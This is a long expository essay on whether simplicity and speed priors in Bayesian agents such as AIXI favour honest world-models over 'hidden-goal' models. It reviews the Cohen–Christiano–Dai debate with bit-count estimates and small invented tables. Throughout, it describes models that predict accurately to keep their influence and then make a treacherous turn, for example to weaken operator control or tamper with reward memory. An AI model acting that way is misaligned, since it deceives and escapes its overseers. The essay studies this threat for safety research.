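# Bounded-Compute Bayesian Agents: Can a Simplicity Prior Rule Out Capable Models with Hidden Goals?

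## Bayesian agents, description length and hidden goals

A Bayesian agent is a decision-maker that holds many hypotheses about its environment, gives each a numerical weight, and updates the weights as it makes observations. Mathematicians can describe such an agent exactly, even when the hypotheses are all possible computer programs. In that case, some of the programs that predict an environment well are themselves capable agents with their own goals. Such a program might predict accurately for a long time only to keep its influence, then make a false prediction when that would serve its goal.

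Researchers have studied whether the agent's prior can rule out these programs by favouring short programs, fast programs or some combination of the two. Much of the hope rests on agents with bounded compute, which limit or penalise the computation that their hypotheses use. Unbounded agents cannot exist, and a program that schemes presumably needs more computation than one that only predicts, although this presumption is contested.

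### World-models and their weights

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, set out the standard construction. The agent starts with a countable class of world-models. A world-model is a program that takes the history so far (actions, observations, rewards) together with the agent's next action, and returns a probability for each possible next observation and reward. Each world-model ν has a prior weight w(ν) above zero, and the weights sum to one. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the new weight, called the posterior:

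w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P_ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · P_ν′(h)

Here P_ν(h) is the probability that ν assigned, step by step, to the observations that followed the agent's actions. The denominator sums over the whole class, so it is the same for every model. A model that gave high probability to what happened gains weight, while one that gave zero probability to something that happened drops to zero permanently. *AIXIjs* (2017), a paper on a software demonstration of such agents, presents this as a generalisation of Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation, because Bayes' rule eliminates refuted models and also shifts weight from models that fit worse to models that fit better.

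The agent can use these weights in two ways. It can average the predictions of all models, weighting each by its current probability, and plan with the result, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call the Bayes mixture in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. Or it can pick the single most probable model (the maximum a posteriori or MAP model) and plan as if that model were true, as the agent in both of their papers does at the start of each episode. The choice matters for hidden goals because a dangerous model affects a MAP agent's plan only if it is the most probable model, in which case the plan depends on that model alone. With the mixture, every dangerous model has a small influence on the plan, and these influences add up.

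Neither method has any guarantees unless the class contains the true environment or a program that predicts exactly as well. Nobody knows the true environment in advance, so the class has to be huge, and the usual choice is every computable environment.

### Description length and the universal prior

Equal weights are impossible over an infinite class because they would not sum to one. The usual remedy is a form of Occam's razor that gives simpler programs higher weights. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) measures simplicity by program length in bits. A string of one million ones is simple because a few words describe it, while a random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the same measure applies to world-models because they are programs too.

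Ray Solomonoff's universal prior (1964) converts program lengths into probabilities. It is defined using a universal computer, one that can run any program, with coin flips as its input. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define the prior probability of a sequence as the chance that the computer's output begins with that sequence. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. If several programs make the same predictions, their weights add, and the shortest contributes most.

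Solomonoff proved that a predictor with this prior learns any computable environment. In Hutter's statement of the result for binary data, the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities, summed over an infinite future, have an expected total of at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, give or take a constant. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is roughly 350. This is a strong guarantee for ordinary prediction, but it limits only the total error. It allows a few hundred confident and completely wrong forecasts, which may happen at any time, including when they would do the most harm.

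Every description length in this theory depends on the reference machine, the universal computer used to measure it. The standard reply is that the choice of machine hardly matters, because any universal computer can imitate any other after reading an interpreter, a program of fixed length. Changing machines can therefore lengthen the shortest program for any object by at most the interpreter's length, which is why Hutter calls Kolmogorov complexity nearly independent of the machine.

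The reply is weaker than it sounds when two models are being compared. Suppose the interpreters between two machines take a bits in one direction and b bits in the other. Changing machines may lengthen one model's description by up to a bits and shorten the other's by up to b, so the gap between them can move by as much as a + b. A model whose description is 5 bits shorter than another's on one machine may have one that is 5 bits longer on a different machine. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, that the choice of machine may in practice be more than a theoretical nuisance.

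### AIXI and bounded compute

AIXI is Hutter's agent that combines the universal prior with planning. In each cycle it considers every environment program that reproduces the history so far, weights each by 2^(−length), and takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted total of future reward. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. They say that no other agent does better on average across computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment.

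Nobody can run this agent, because weighing the programs correctly requires knowing what each one outputs, and no general method can tell whether a program that has run silently for a million steps will ever print anything. Hutter noted in 2003 that one can still approach the right action by running more programs for longer, though one never knows whether one has reached it. Leike and Hutter later showed that even this fails for an agent with an infinite horizon, under the usual iterative definition of future reward. Exact ties are part of the problem, because it is hard to find out that two actions are equally good, even though either would do. Step-by-step approximation works again if the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best and computes future reward by a recursive definition.

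AIXI also cannot represent itself as a part of the world, because it is uncomputable and considers only computable world-models, as Genewein and colleagues point out.

One way to bound compute is to cap the length and running time of programs. Hutter's direct version keeps the mixture but admits only world-models of at most l bits that run in at most t steps. Computing the mixture's prediction then takes time proportional to 2^l · t, and planning multiplies that further. Even at l = 100 there are about 10^30 candidate programs, so the result is computable but impractical. Hutter's better-known bounded agent, AIXItl, caps policies (programs that choose actions) instead of world-models. It searches for policies that come with a proof that they never overestimate their own expected reward, runs all that fit the caps, and in each cycle follows the one with the highest estimate. Each cycle again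 takes time of the order of 2^l · t.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) goes further and replaces the universal class with a small class of models that a computer can average efficiently. In the implementation that *AIXIjs* describes, these are Markov models, which predict from a fixed number of recent symbols. Each model is a short table of frequencies, too small to encode an agent with a plan, so this class presumably has no hidden-goal problem. However, restricting AIXI to such models removes most of what made it interesting.

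The other way to bound compute is to penalize its use. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a factor β below 1 for every step of computation the model uses, which makes it a kind of speed prior. Cohen and colleagues instead penalize memory, applying a factor β for each cell of working memory that a model has available while it predicts the events of an episode. Because a penalty of either kind is fixed, a model can overcome it by predicting better than its rivals, but no amount of evidence can restore a model that a cap has excluded.

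Either one can work against good models. Hutter worries that a cap may exclude the true model when the environment itself takes a lot of computation, as with a strong opponent in a strategic game or the chemistry of biomolecules. He also observes that shorter programs are often slower. For example, short, slow programs and long, fast ones can both compute the digits of π.

### Honest models and hidden-goal models

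An honest model makes predictions without choosing them for their effects. A hidden-goal model contains or amounts to an agent with a goal. It predicts accurately at first because accuracy keeps its weight high, then mispredicts when a false prediction would serve its goal. The point at which it starts acting on that goal is called the treacherous turn. Various authors call these models malign, treacherous, deceptive or consequentialist, and some call them daemons.

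A program that outputs only probabilities can affect the world through the agent that uses its predictions. If the agent plans with a model that predicts a large reward for opening a certain valve, the agent opens the valve, and the model has caused whatever follows. The model loses its weight when the reward doesn't come, but by then the open valve may already have achieved the model's hidden goal.

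A capable model with a hidden goal is worse than a model that is simply wrong, because it fails when a bad forecast most advances its goal, which may well be when the forecast does the agent most harm. By contrast, a program that copies a good predictor for a thousand steps and then prints zeros fails at an arbitrary moment, and an agent can usually tolerate one bad forecast.

Two models can also fit the data equally well when neither has a goal. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two possible world-models. A human operator types the agent's reward into a computer. The reward is what the operator enters in the first model, and whatever the computer's memory holds in the second. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models can be accurate about everything the agent has seen. Their predictions differ if the agent arranges for someone to alter the memory, which it has never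 tried. If the agent believes the second model, it has a reason to try this.

The class of all programs contains everything computable, so it almost certainly includes programs with hidden goals. The important question is how much weight they have.

### The odds between two models

Let H be an honest model and G a hidden-goal model, and let the prior penalise both length and running time:

w(ν) ∝ 2^(−length(ν)) · β^(steps(ν))

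Here steps(ν) is a fixed number for each model, say the most steps it needs for one prediction. Divide the posterior weight of H by that of G. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for both and cancels, as does the constant that makes the prior sum to one:

w(H | h) / w(G | h) = 2^(length(G) − length(H)) · β^(steps(H) − steps(G)) · P_H(h) / P_G(h)

Take logarithms to base 2 and write λ for log2(1/β), which is the charge per step in bits:

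log2 odds of H over G = (length(G) − length(H)) + λ · (steps(G) − steps(H)) + log2(P_H(h) / P_G(h))

All terms are in bits, and a positive total favours H. The first term is the extra length of the hidden-goal model, the second is its extra running time converted to bits, and the third is the evidence. As long as G gives the same probabilities as H to everything the agent observes, the ratio in the third term is 1 and its logarithm is zero, however many observations the agent makes. The odds between H and G therefore stay at their prior value until the treacherous turn.

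In a small invented example, an agent has three models, H, G and C, of a process that emits one binary symbol at a time. H and G both give probability 0.9 to each of the ten symbols that appear, while C gives each symbol probability 0.5. There is no penalty for steps yet, so λ is zero.

| Model | Length | Steps per prediction | Probability of the ten symbols | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
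| H (honest) | 100 bits | 1,000 | 0.349 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| G (hidden goal) | 104 bits | 3,000 | 0.349 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| C (coin) | 97 bits | 100 | 0.001 | 88.3% | 2.1% |

The ten symbols count decisively against the coin model, which started as the most probable because it is short. The odds between H and G stay at 16 to 1. G's probability still rises more than eightfold, because any evidence for the honest model H is equally evidence for G, which imitates it.

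Suppose that G acts on its hidden goal at the eleventh symbol and gives probability 0.001 to the symbol that occurs, while H gives it 0.9. The evidence term rises by 9.8 bits, and the odds in favour of H rise to 14,400 to 1. Bayes' rule penalizes G as soon as the symbol is observed, but by then the agent has already made its prediction. With the lengths in the table this does little damage, because an agent that uses the most probable model was already following H, and the mixture gave G a weight of under 6%. But if G were 96 bits long, 4 bits shorter than H, it would lead by 16 to 1 for as long as its predictions matched H's, and the agent would rely on G at the eleventh symbol.

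A penalty on computation can fix this case. The shorter G still uses 2,000 more steps than H, so any λ above 0.002 bits per step puts H back ahead of G. But λ also has an upper limit. H is 3 bits longer than the coin model C and uses 900 more steps, and ten symbols provide only 8.5 bits of evidence for H over C, so the agent favors C if λ is above about 0.006. The hidden-goal model then still ranks below H, but the agent is useless. More data raise the upper limit, because H gains on C with every symbol, but don't change the lower limit. If G were both shorter and faster than H, no positive penalty would help.

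The question is therefore whether some prior ranks every capable hidden-goal model below an honest model that is still useful. Without "useful", the answer is trivially yes, because a harsh enough penalty leaves only models too crude to scheme or to predict. "Capable" excludes hidden-goal models too weak to predict well or to choose when to act on their goals. "Every" is a demanding condition, because one hidden-goal model at the top of the ranking is enough to take over an agent that follows the most probable model.

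The margin that honest models need over hidden-goal models depends on how the agent uses its weights. If the agent follows the most probable model, any positive margin is enough. If it uses the mixture, the honest models must outweigh all the hidden-goal models combined, which a margin over each one separately does not guarantee. For example, sixteen different hidden-goal models, each 4 bits longer than H, together have as much weight as H. There may be a great many hidden-goal models, because one accurate predictor could serve many different goals. The margin needed in the mixture therefore depends on how many bits a hidden goal adds to a predictor and how many distinct goals fit into those bits.

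## The cost in bits of adding a hidden goal to an accurate predictor

In a 2019 online discussion with Wei Dai and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Michael Cohen argued that a hidden goal always makes a predictor longer and slower. Cohen, who is first author on the two papers on unambitious agents, was defending an early version of his agent, which follows its most probable world-model. Dai had suggested that this model might be a superintelligence that predicts the agent's human operator accurately until it gives a false prediction in order to take control.

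Cohen replied by comparing two programs. To predict the operator, the superintelligence must use some algorithm, which he called algorithm A. Algorithm B is the whole superintelligence, which decides to run A, runs it, at some point works out when to make a treacherous turn, and then makes it. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower, and a prior that penalizes computation ranks it below A. In the same discussion, Cohen also contended that a program for "do science" is shorter than one for "do science" plus "treacherous turn".

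Nobody has to know how to write A for this argument to work. B can't win by being cleverer, because A uses whatever discoveries B makes about prediction. The argument has four premises:

1. A capable hidden-goal model predicts accurately before its turn, so it contains a procedure A that computes accurate predictions.
2. A by itself is also a world-model in the agent's class.
3. A is shorter and faster than B, because B consists of A and the instructions for a turn.
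4. A and B give the same probabilities to everything the agent observes before the turn, so the evidence cannot favour B.

If all four hold, A outranks B for as long as B behaves well. The agent's class contains A if it contains every program. If the class is instead capped by length or running time, any cap that admits B also admits A, provided that A is shorter and faster than B.

The premise about evidence is true of A, but it need not be true of other honest models. Suppose each symbol in a sequence matches a certain forecast with probability 0.91. B assigns this probability correctly, while an honest model H assigns 0.90. B then gains an average of about 0.0008 bits per symbol on H, which offsets being 10 bits longer after roughly 12,000 symbols. Cohen's argument still holds in this case only because A makes the same forecasts as B and is also one of the available models. The argument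 therefore depends on whether A can be written as a separate program shorter than B.

### Whether the predictor is a separable part

A short program can generate a component that is much longer than the program itself. For example, a program can compute the first million digits of π with a few lines of code and then use them as a table. Storing the table directly would take about 3.3 million bits.

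Christiano made this objection when he and Cohen returned to the subject in 2021. Suppose the honest model is a direct simulation of a human. A different model could run a program X, then run X's output as a program. If X prints the simulation from a compressed description, the second model is shorter than the simulation even though it runs the simulation as a subroutine. This example shows, without involving a hidden goal, that a subroutine isn't always simpler than the model that runs it.

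One reply is to choose a better honest model, one that runs X and then X's output but leaves out any turn. Christiano anticipated this reply and thought the real dispute was whether it always works. It clearly works if X is an ordinary decompression routine. But X might be an agent that writes a good predictor because doing so serves its goal. Deleting the goal from that program removes the agent's reason to write the predictor, so the accurate predictions disappear along with the turn.

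"Do science" has the same ambiguity. A program that does science needs some standard of success to choose which hypotheses to examine and which approximations to accept. An honest version could use accuracy as its standard, while a hidden-goal version could have some other goal and work out that accuracy serves it for now, because only accurate models keep their weight. Both programs then consist of a reasoner and a goal, so the one with the shorter goal is the shorter program.

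Accuracy probably takes few bits to specify as a goal, since a program can score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. But there are many other possible goals, and if even one takes fewer bits and leads to the same good predictions, the simplicity prior favors the hidden-goal version over the honest one. The hidden-goal version needs some computation to work out that accuracy is useful, but not necessarily any extra bits. In 2019, Dai went further and suggested that specifying an agent with a reason to invent A might take fewer bits than writing A down.

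Christiano pointed out that if the predictor could always be separated from the goal, inner alignment (the problem of ensuring that a learned model has the goal its designers intended) would need no further solution, because designers could use the simplest model. Cohen agreed that this was his main view and said he worked on inner alignment in case it was wrong. Christiano thought it was clearly wrong in the limit and probably wrong for smaller models too, although he wanted someone to study the smaller ones more seriously.

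### The price of a goal and a trigger

Suppose that the predictor is separable after all. The hidden-goal model then needs extra instructions that specify a goal and determine when to turn.

The simplest trigger is a fixed time, such as "turn after step N". An arbitrary number up to a trillion takes 40 bits to write in binary, or about 50 with a standard code that marks where the number ends. The same code takes about 28 bits for an arbitrary number up to a million. Round numbers take fewer bits because they have short descriptions, such as "ten to the twelfth" for a trillion.

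However, a fixed time is a poor trigger for a capable model. It is unrelated to what is happening at step N, so the model will probably start mispredicting when a false prediction achieves nothing. A capable hidden-goal model has to choose when to mispredict, but it can do this with its goal and its ability to plan, without a separate trigger. An agent that picks whichever prediction best serves its goal will predict accurately while that helps and mispredict when that helps more.

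A planner can be very short if running time doesn't matter. It can try every sequence of future predictions, use A to forecast what each would lead to, and keep the sequence with the best result. But a hundred yes-or-no predictions allow about 10^30 sequences, so this planner is too slow to use. Faster planners presumably take more bits, but if A predicts people, it may already contain a planner, because one way to predict what people will do is to compute what they would plan. The hidden-goal model then only has to refer to that planner, and a reference to one place in a trillion-bit program takes 40 bits.

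The goal can reuse parts of A in the same way. Defining human welfare from scratch might take an enormous number of bits, but a hidden goal doesn't have to be complicated or sensible. If A already represents a million concepts and the goal is to maximize whatever one of them represents, 20 bits are enough to specify the concept.

As an invented estimate, the reference to the planner might take 40 bits, the goal 20, and the instructions that connect them to the model's output 60, for a total of 120 bits. The total could easily be several times larger for a predictor with no planner to reuse, or smaller for one whose parts are easy to connect.

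Most of these extra bits are needed to specify an agent in the first place. In a separate exchange about agents that evolve inside a simulated world and control a prediction, Cohen estimated that the decision to make a treacherous turn adds only about 5 bits, with a range of 1 to 12. At 5 bits, one in 32 such groups of agents would use its control to make a treacherous turn.

If the prior also penalizes computation, the extra computation adds to the total. At 0.004 bits per step, which is within the useful range in the earlier example with H, G and C, 2,000 extra steps of planning add 8 bits. Dai worried that the penalty per step would have to be much smaller than this before an agent could consider realistic models of the world, since these need a great deal of computation. The prior would then depend almost entirely on length.

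### Bounds on the difference in length

Let h be the length of the shortest honest model that predicts to a given standard. Let g be the length of the shortest capable hidden-goal model that predicts equally well until its turn. Anyone who has the honest model can make a hidden-goal model by adding a turn, which costs a bits. The shortest hidden-goal model can't be longer than this one:

g ≤ h + a

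The same reasoning works in the other direction. Suppose that b bits of instructions can take the shortest hidden-goal model and remove its turn, leaving an honest predictor. Then:

h ≤ g + b

Together these inequalities limit the lead in length that the honest model can have over the hidden-goal model:

−b ≤ g − h ≤ a

Cohen's argument needs g − h to be positive, but the bounds allow it to be negative, because removing a turn can add bits. If the shortest hidden-goal model consists of an honest predictor and a turn, deleting the turn leaves a shorter program, so h is less than g. But if it is an agent that predicts because of its goal, there may be no separate turn to delete. The program that removes the turn then has to run the whole agent and extract what it believes instead of what it would output, which can take extra instructions.

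That may still take few bits. If the agent computes its honest forecast before deciding what to output, the extra instructions can read the forecast from memory. Picking one memory cell out of a trillion takes 40 bits, and picking one moment out of a trillion in the agent's running time takes another 40. Adding 20 bits for the instructions that read the forecast brings b to 100. With the earlier estimate of 120 bits for a, the difference g − h is between −100 and 120. The prior odds based on length alone could be anything from 10^30 to 1 against the honest model to 10^36 to 1 in its favour.

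A fairly short set of instructions is always enough to add a turn to an honest predictor, at least if the prior does not penalize running time, so the honest model's lead is never large. Removing the turn might take a much longer set if the agent's beliefs are spread through its computation and never appear as a forecast in one place. In that case b could be far more than 100 bits, and so could the hidden-goal model's lead.

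Whether A or B is shorter also depends on the reference machine, because changing the machine could well shift the gap between their lengths by more than a hundred bits. Someone who accepts Cohen's argument that B is A plus further instructions can reply that B will be longer on any reasonable machine. Without that premise, we have no reason to expect the same one to be longer on every machine.

### Small differences and large odds

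Each extra bit halves a program's prior weight, so the prior odds between two models depend only on how many bits longer one is than the other. A difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the shorter model, and a difference of 100 bits gives about 10^30 to 1. These odds are the same whether the models are a thousand bits long or a trillion. Each trillion-bit model has a tiny prior weight, but the factor the two weights share cancels in their ratio.

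Intuitions about simplicity are a poor guide to how strongly the prior favors one program over another. If two programs of about a trillion bits each differ in length by 100 bits, the difference is one part in ten billion. Nobody could tell by inspecting them which was simpler, yet the prior would make the shorter one about 10^30 times more probable.

In 2021 Christiano used similar numbers to argue against Cohen. He said it wouldn't be very surprising if the honest version of a trillion-bit model needed 100 bits more than an effective hidden-goal version. He would have been more surprised if the shortest models of the two kinds were almost exactly the same length, unless a model's skills and values were very cleanly separated. The two bounds make this condition precise. If skills and values are cleanly separated, adding or removing a goal takes few bits, so the lengths must be close. Otherwise,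 h may be much larger than g.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model would need fewer bits, for the reason he had given in 2019. He said he had thought of the possible error in this guess as normally distributed noise in the number of bits. If the noise has a spread of even 50 bits, an estimated 10-bit advantage makes the honest model only slightly more likely than not to need fewer bits, and being wrong could be disastrous. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) is a post about a learner that asks a human for help when its plausible models disagree. In the discussion of the post, Christiano gave significant probability to hidden-goal models outweighing the true model by a factor of 2^100 or more, which would make safety theorems for such learners almost useless in practice.

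### Many small weights in one mixture

Even if the honest model is always shorter, the prior never excludes the hidden-goal model. The weight 2^(−n) is above zero for every length n, and multiplying it by β for each step of computation reduces it but never to zero. Cohen's claim that B loses therefore means only that B ranks below A. A mixture still gives some weight to B and to every variant of B with a different goal.

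The total influence of these variants is limited if each is an honest predictor with a turn added. Suppose each variant of an honest predictor H consists of H, c bits of instructions that every variant needs, and a code for the particular goal and trigger. The computer must be able to tell where each code ends, so no code can be the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, a standard result about such codes, the sum of 2^(−length) over all of them is at most 1. The variants of H therefore have a combined weight of at most 2^(−c) times the weight of H, even if there are infinitely many goals.

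The length of the shared instructions matters more than the number of goals. Suppose the shared instructions take c = 6 bits and there are 2^30 (about a billion) variants, each with a 30-bit code. Each variant is 36 bits longer than H and has about one 70-billionth of H's weight, so none of them comes close to being the most probable model. Together they have 1/64 of H's weight, or about 1.5% of the combined total. If c is 100, as in the invented estimate above, their combined weight is negligible. Hidden-goal models can therefore have a large share of the weight only if the shared instructions are very short or if there are hidden-goal models that don't consist of an honest predictor with a turn added.

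Counting models without weighting them can mislead. Christiano noted that if a hidden-goal model is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding meaningless bits to it gives around 2^100 hidden-goal models that are all still shorter. This is a serious problem for a method that has to catch wrong models one at a time. But the weight of each padded copy falls as the number of copies rises, and honest models can be padded too, so padding doesn't change the two groups' shares of a mixture.

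Hidden-goal models with a small share of the weight can change the agent's decision when two actions have similar predicted rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and honest models with 98% of the weight predict a reward of 0.70 for one action and 0.69 for another. Hidden-goal models with the other 2% predict 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. The mixture then predicts 0.686 for the first and 0.696 for the second, so the agent chooses the second. With these weights, the hidden-goal models could not reverse the decision if the honest models' predictions for the two actions differed by more than about 0.02.

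This example assumes that the hidden-goal models all push in the same direction. Cohen observed in 2021 that models with different goals must make different false predictions to have different effects. Some of their influence would then cancel out, though they might still share a useful first step, such as weakening the operator's control.

### Cohen and Christiano on the most probable model

In his 2019 exchange with Christiano, Cohen relied on the difference between a mixture and a single winner. He put the chance that hidden-goal models would dominate his early prior at about one in five. He conceded that this was very high for a safety proposal, but Christiano asked why it wasn't higher.

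Cohen answered that Christiano's case concerned a mixture of models. He was willing to bet that hidden-goal models with a combined 1/10 or even 1/50 of the posterior could take over the world if they worked together. Such models can't combine their weights in an agent that follows only the most probable model. He also expected the methods they use to gain weight to have short descriptions. Honest models using the same methods would then compete with the hidden-goal models, each of which would need extra bits to specify an agent that chooses to use those methods.

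Christiano thought that a single hidden-goal model could plausibly be the most probable model. Cohen had assumed that Christiano expected such models to have a small total share, because Christiano had earlier suggested that their weight in the universal prior might exceed one in a million or one in a billion. Christiano saw no reason for the methods to be elegant, and he doubted that following the most probable model helped. He argued that some model will happen to be slightly more compressible than the others, so choosing the most probable one is roughly like drawing a model at random from the prior.

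If Christiano is right about this, hidden-goal models with a 2% share have a constant 2% influence on a mixture agent, but about a 2% chance of gaining complete control of an agent that follows the most probable model. The second agent is therefore not obviously safer.

The comparison with a random draw fails for hidden-goal models of the kind Cohen described. If the hidden-goal model B is the honest model A plus a treacherous turn, any compression that shortens B's predictor shortens A by the same amount, so A remains shorter. A hidden-goal model can be shortest by chance only if its length varies independently of the honest model's, which requires it to compute its predictions differently. Christiano thought such alternative methods would be common. Cohen attributed the disagreement to different intuitions and said he wouldn't stake anything on his own.

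## When a reasoning agent is shorter than the predictor it would write

Cohen's argument compares a predictor with the same predictor plus instructions for a treacherous turn. Dai and Christiano thought this was the wrong comparison, because a hidden-goal model need not contain a finished predictor. Its program might specify only a reasoning agent that works out how to predict once it is running. If that program is shorter than the predictor the agent comes up with, the simplicity prior favours the hidden-goal model.

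### Long approximations of short laws

A good predictor of the real world may be long because it has to be fast. The exact laws of physics probably have a short description, but Dai pointed out that the time an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system grows exponentially with the system's size. A prior that penalizes computation heavily gives such a simulation almost no weight, so the leading models will be faster approximations, which can be far longer than the laws themselves. For example, the equations for the motion of air fit on one page, but the programs that solve them in time for tomorrow's weather forecast are hundreds of thousands of lines long, partly because they use separate approximations for clouds and turbulence.

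Christiano made the argument by counting bits. Suppose that physics takes n bits to specify and a reasonable fast approximation takes N bits, with N much larger than n. Reaching the approximation directly from the prior takes all N bits. A reasoner uses n bits to arrive at the physics and then deduces the approximation, which takes computation but no further bits.

The n bits count against the reasoner in one of two ways. Its program may contain the laws of physics, which makes the program n bits longer, or it may infer the laws from observations, in which case its early predictions are worse and it loses roughly n bits of evidence. The reasoner's own length, which Christiano treats as small, also counts against it. If that length is r bits, the reasoner beats the written-out approximation when n + r is less than N.

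As an invented example, let n be 1,000 bits, r 50,000 and N a million. The reasoner then needs 51,000 bits, which is 949,000 fewer than the written-out approximation. More data can't reduce the advantage this gives the reasoner, because it makes the same predictions as the approximation it deduced, at least until it starts acting on its hidden goal.

The million bits in this example is the length of a program that predicts quickly from its first step. The approximation's Kolmogorov complexity is smaller, at most 51,000 bits, because running the reasoner's 51,000-bit program produces the approximation.

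The reasoner's lead also depends on the limit on compute. Without one, an exact simulation of physics would need about 1,000 bits, plus some to pick out the agent's observations, and would probably beat both the reasoner and the predictor it would write. Christiano thought that hidden-goal models would win even without a limit, but his argument involves whole simulated worlds.

### The stranded robot

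Dai's example was a robot stranded on a planet without technology. He asked for the shortest program that would get the robot off the planet and eventually to another star. The robot would have to solve a long series of problems and invent new algorithms for some of them. A program that listed all the solutions would work, but it could be much longer than a general intelligence that found each solution as needed.

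Dai added that this intelligence would probably want to reach a star only as a means to something else, since many final goals call for interstellar travel. That is true of a program drawn at random from the simplicity prior, because the weights of all those goals add up. But Dai had asked about the shortest program, which would have one of those goals only if that goal took fewer bits than "reach another star", however many such goals there are.

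The example makes it plausible that a general problem-solver is shorter than its collected solutions. The human genome also supports this. It holds about 6 billion bits, and the people who develop from it have worked out far more than that, although they also had to learn from the world.

However, the robot example is weak evidence that the reasoner must have a goal in the world. A program that controls a robot has to choose actions for their effects, so any short program that gets the robot to a star is likely to be an agent. A world-model only has to output probabilities, so it might reason about physics and approximations without having a goal for anything outside the program.

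### Whether good approximations are short

Cohen's first reply was that N may not be large. He bet that if an efficient approximation of quantum physics exists, it has a short and elegant mathematical description. More generally, he thought the algorithms most useful to humanity tend to be short. He also thought a reasoner would often discover a simple ideal method that the prior already contains as a separate program.

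Dai doubted that any efficient approximation exists for quantum physics in general, but he expected tricks for speeding up the simulation of particular things, such as a human mind or parts of one. Christiano also expected fast predictors to be complicated, because of all the heuristics in them.

Existing algorithms don't settle this. The fast Fourier transform, which speeds up many scientific calculations, takes a few lines of code, while weather models are long. Cohen's reply succeeds if one or two short methods provide most of what is needed to predict people and their surroundings, but fails if fast, accurate prediction depends on thousands of special cases.

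Dai also argued that an intelligent program could keep improving its prediction method until it predicted better than any fixed method. Cohen answered that the whole series of improvements can count as a single prediction algorithm. Cohen is right, because any computable series of improvements is an algorithm. But the honest predictor must then contain the procedure that finds the improvements, so it is a reasoner too.

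### Whether reasoning is just Bayesian updating

Cohen also thought Christiano's count was unfair, because it let the reasoner learn from observations but treated the prior as if it could not be updated on them. Cohen saw good reasoning as the same updating that turns a prior into a posterior, and he pointed out that any reasoner must also start with some ranking of hypotheses. In his view, the speed prior fully carries out the search for fast models that scientists can only approximate.

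Christiano replied that the reasoning he had in mind is not an update on observations. Someone who knows the physics can judge an approximation by calculating how closely it follows the physics. For example, a physicist can calculate from the laws of motion, without ever observing a pendulum, that the simple textbook formula for its period is about 0.2% off when it swings 10 degrees to each side. A reasoner can therefore favour good approximations before they have made any predictions, whereas under a prior based on length, each one gains weight only after its predictions prove accurate.

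Christiano's answer seems right. Updating raises a long approximation above models that predict worse, but not above a short reasoner that makes the same predictions. With the invented numbers, the approximation stays 949,000 bits behind the reasoner. Cohen is right that every reasoner needs a ranking, but Christiano's point was that some rankings put good models earlier than others.

In a later essay, Christiano gave a simpler example of a prior that contains a better prior. He described a programming language in which every character has to be written ten times, so a program of 1,000 characters takes 10,000. If an interpreter for a more efficient language takes 50 characters, or 500 with the repetition, then writing the interpreter followed by the program in the more efficient language takes only 1,500. The shortest programs in the original language will therefore tend to start by setting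 up a better one.

The example shows that indirect descriptions can save many bits, but an interpreter pursues no goal, so it doesn't show that the savings require an agent. Christiano went further and argued that the simplest good priors would be goal-directed, which Cohen disputed.

### A short honest reasoner

Christiano conceded that the prior also contains an honest program that reaches the approximation in about n bits, because a program can specify "do science" without any hidden goal. Cohen thought this settled the dispute in his favour, since he believed adding a treacherous turn would only make "do science" longer. Christiano thought it made no difference, because he was claiming that programs of this kind would dominate the prior.

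An invented example illustrates the remaining dispute. Suppose specifying accuracy as a goal takes 20 bits. Specifying a hidden goal takes 10, but a reasoner with that goal needs another 15 to understand that it is a model whose predictions influence an agent, for a total of 25.

| Model | What the program contains | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation | Physics | 1,000 (but far too slow) |
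| Written-out approximation | The finished approximation | 1,000,000 |
| Honest reasoner | Physics, reasoner, goal of accuracy | 51,020 |
| Hidden-goal reasoner | Physics, reasoner, hidden goal, its situation | 51,025 |

The gap between N and n makes both reasoners far more probable than the directly written predictor, but it doesn't affect the odds between the two reasoners. The honest one is favored by 5 bits, or 32 to 1. If the hidden goal needed 6 fewer bits, the other reasoner would be favored by 1 bit, or 2 to 1. Christiano's count therefore favors a reasoner over the predictor, but it doesn't show that the more probable reasoner has a hidden goal.

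Christiano also objected that even a model that does science in order to predict well is potentially malign. One danger is that a reasoner that aims to be accurate over a long period has a reason to influence what it will have to predict. It might give one false forecast if the agent's response would make the next thousand observations easier to predict. An honest reasoner must aim only to make the current forecast as accurate as possible, ignoring what the forecast causes.

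In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to a similar appeal to simpler honest models because nobody knows how to get such a model directly. An idealized Bayesian agent doesn't need anyone to find the honest reasoner, because its prior covers all programs. But its safety depends on the honest reasoner being shorter than a dishonest one, and nobody has proved that it is.

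### A search with no further goal

Cohen tried to describe a way to get fast approximations for the prior without an agent. For a world-model ν that needs k steps of computation per episode, the approximation would be the model that best fits ν among all those that need only log k steps. Cohen measured the fit by KL divergence, the average number of bits lost by using the approximation's probabilities instead of ν's.

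The instructions "find the best fast approximation of ν" are short, so this model's description is only a constant number of bits longer than that of ν. They also refer to nothing outside the calculation, since the search scores each approximation by comparing its probabilities with those of ν and ignores any effect on the world.

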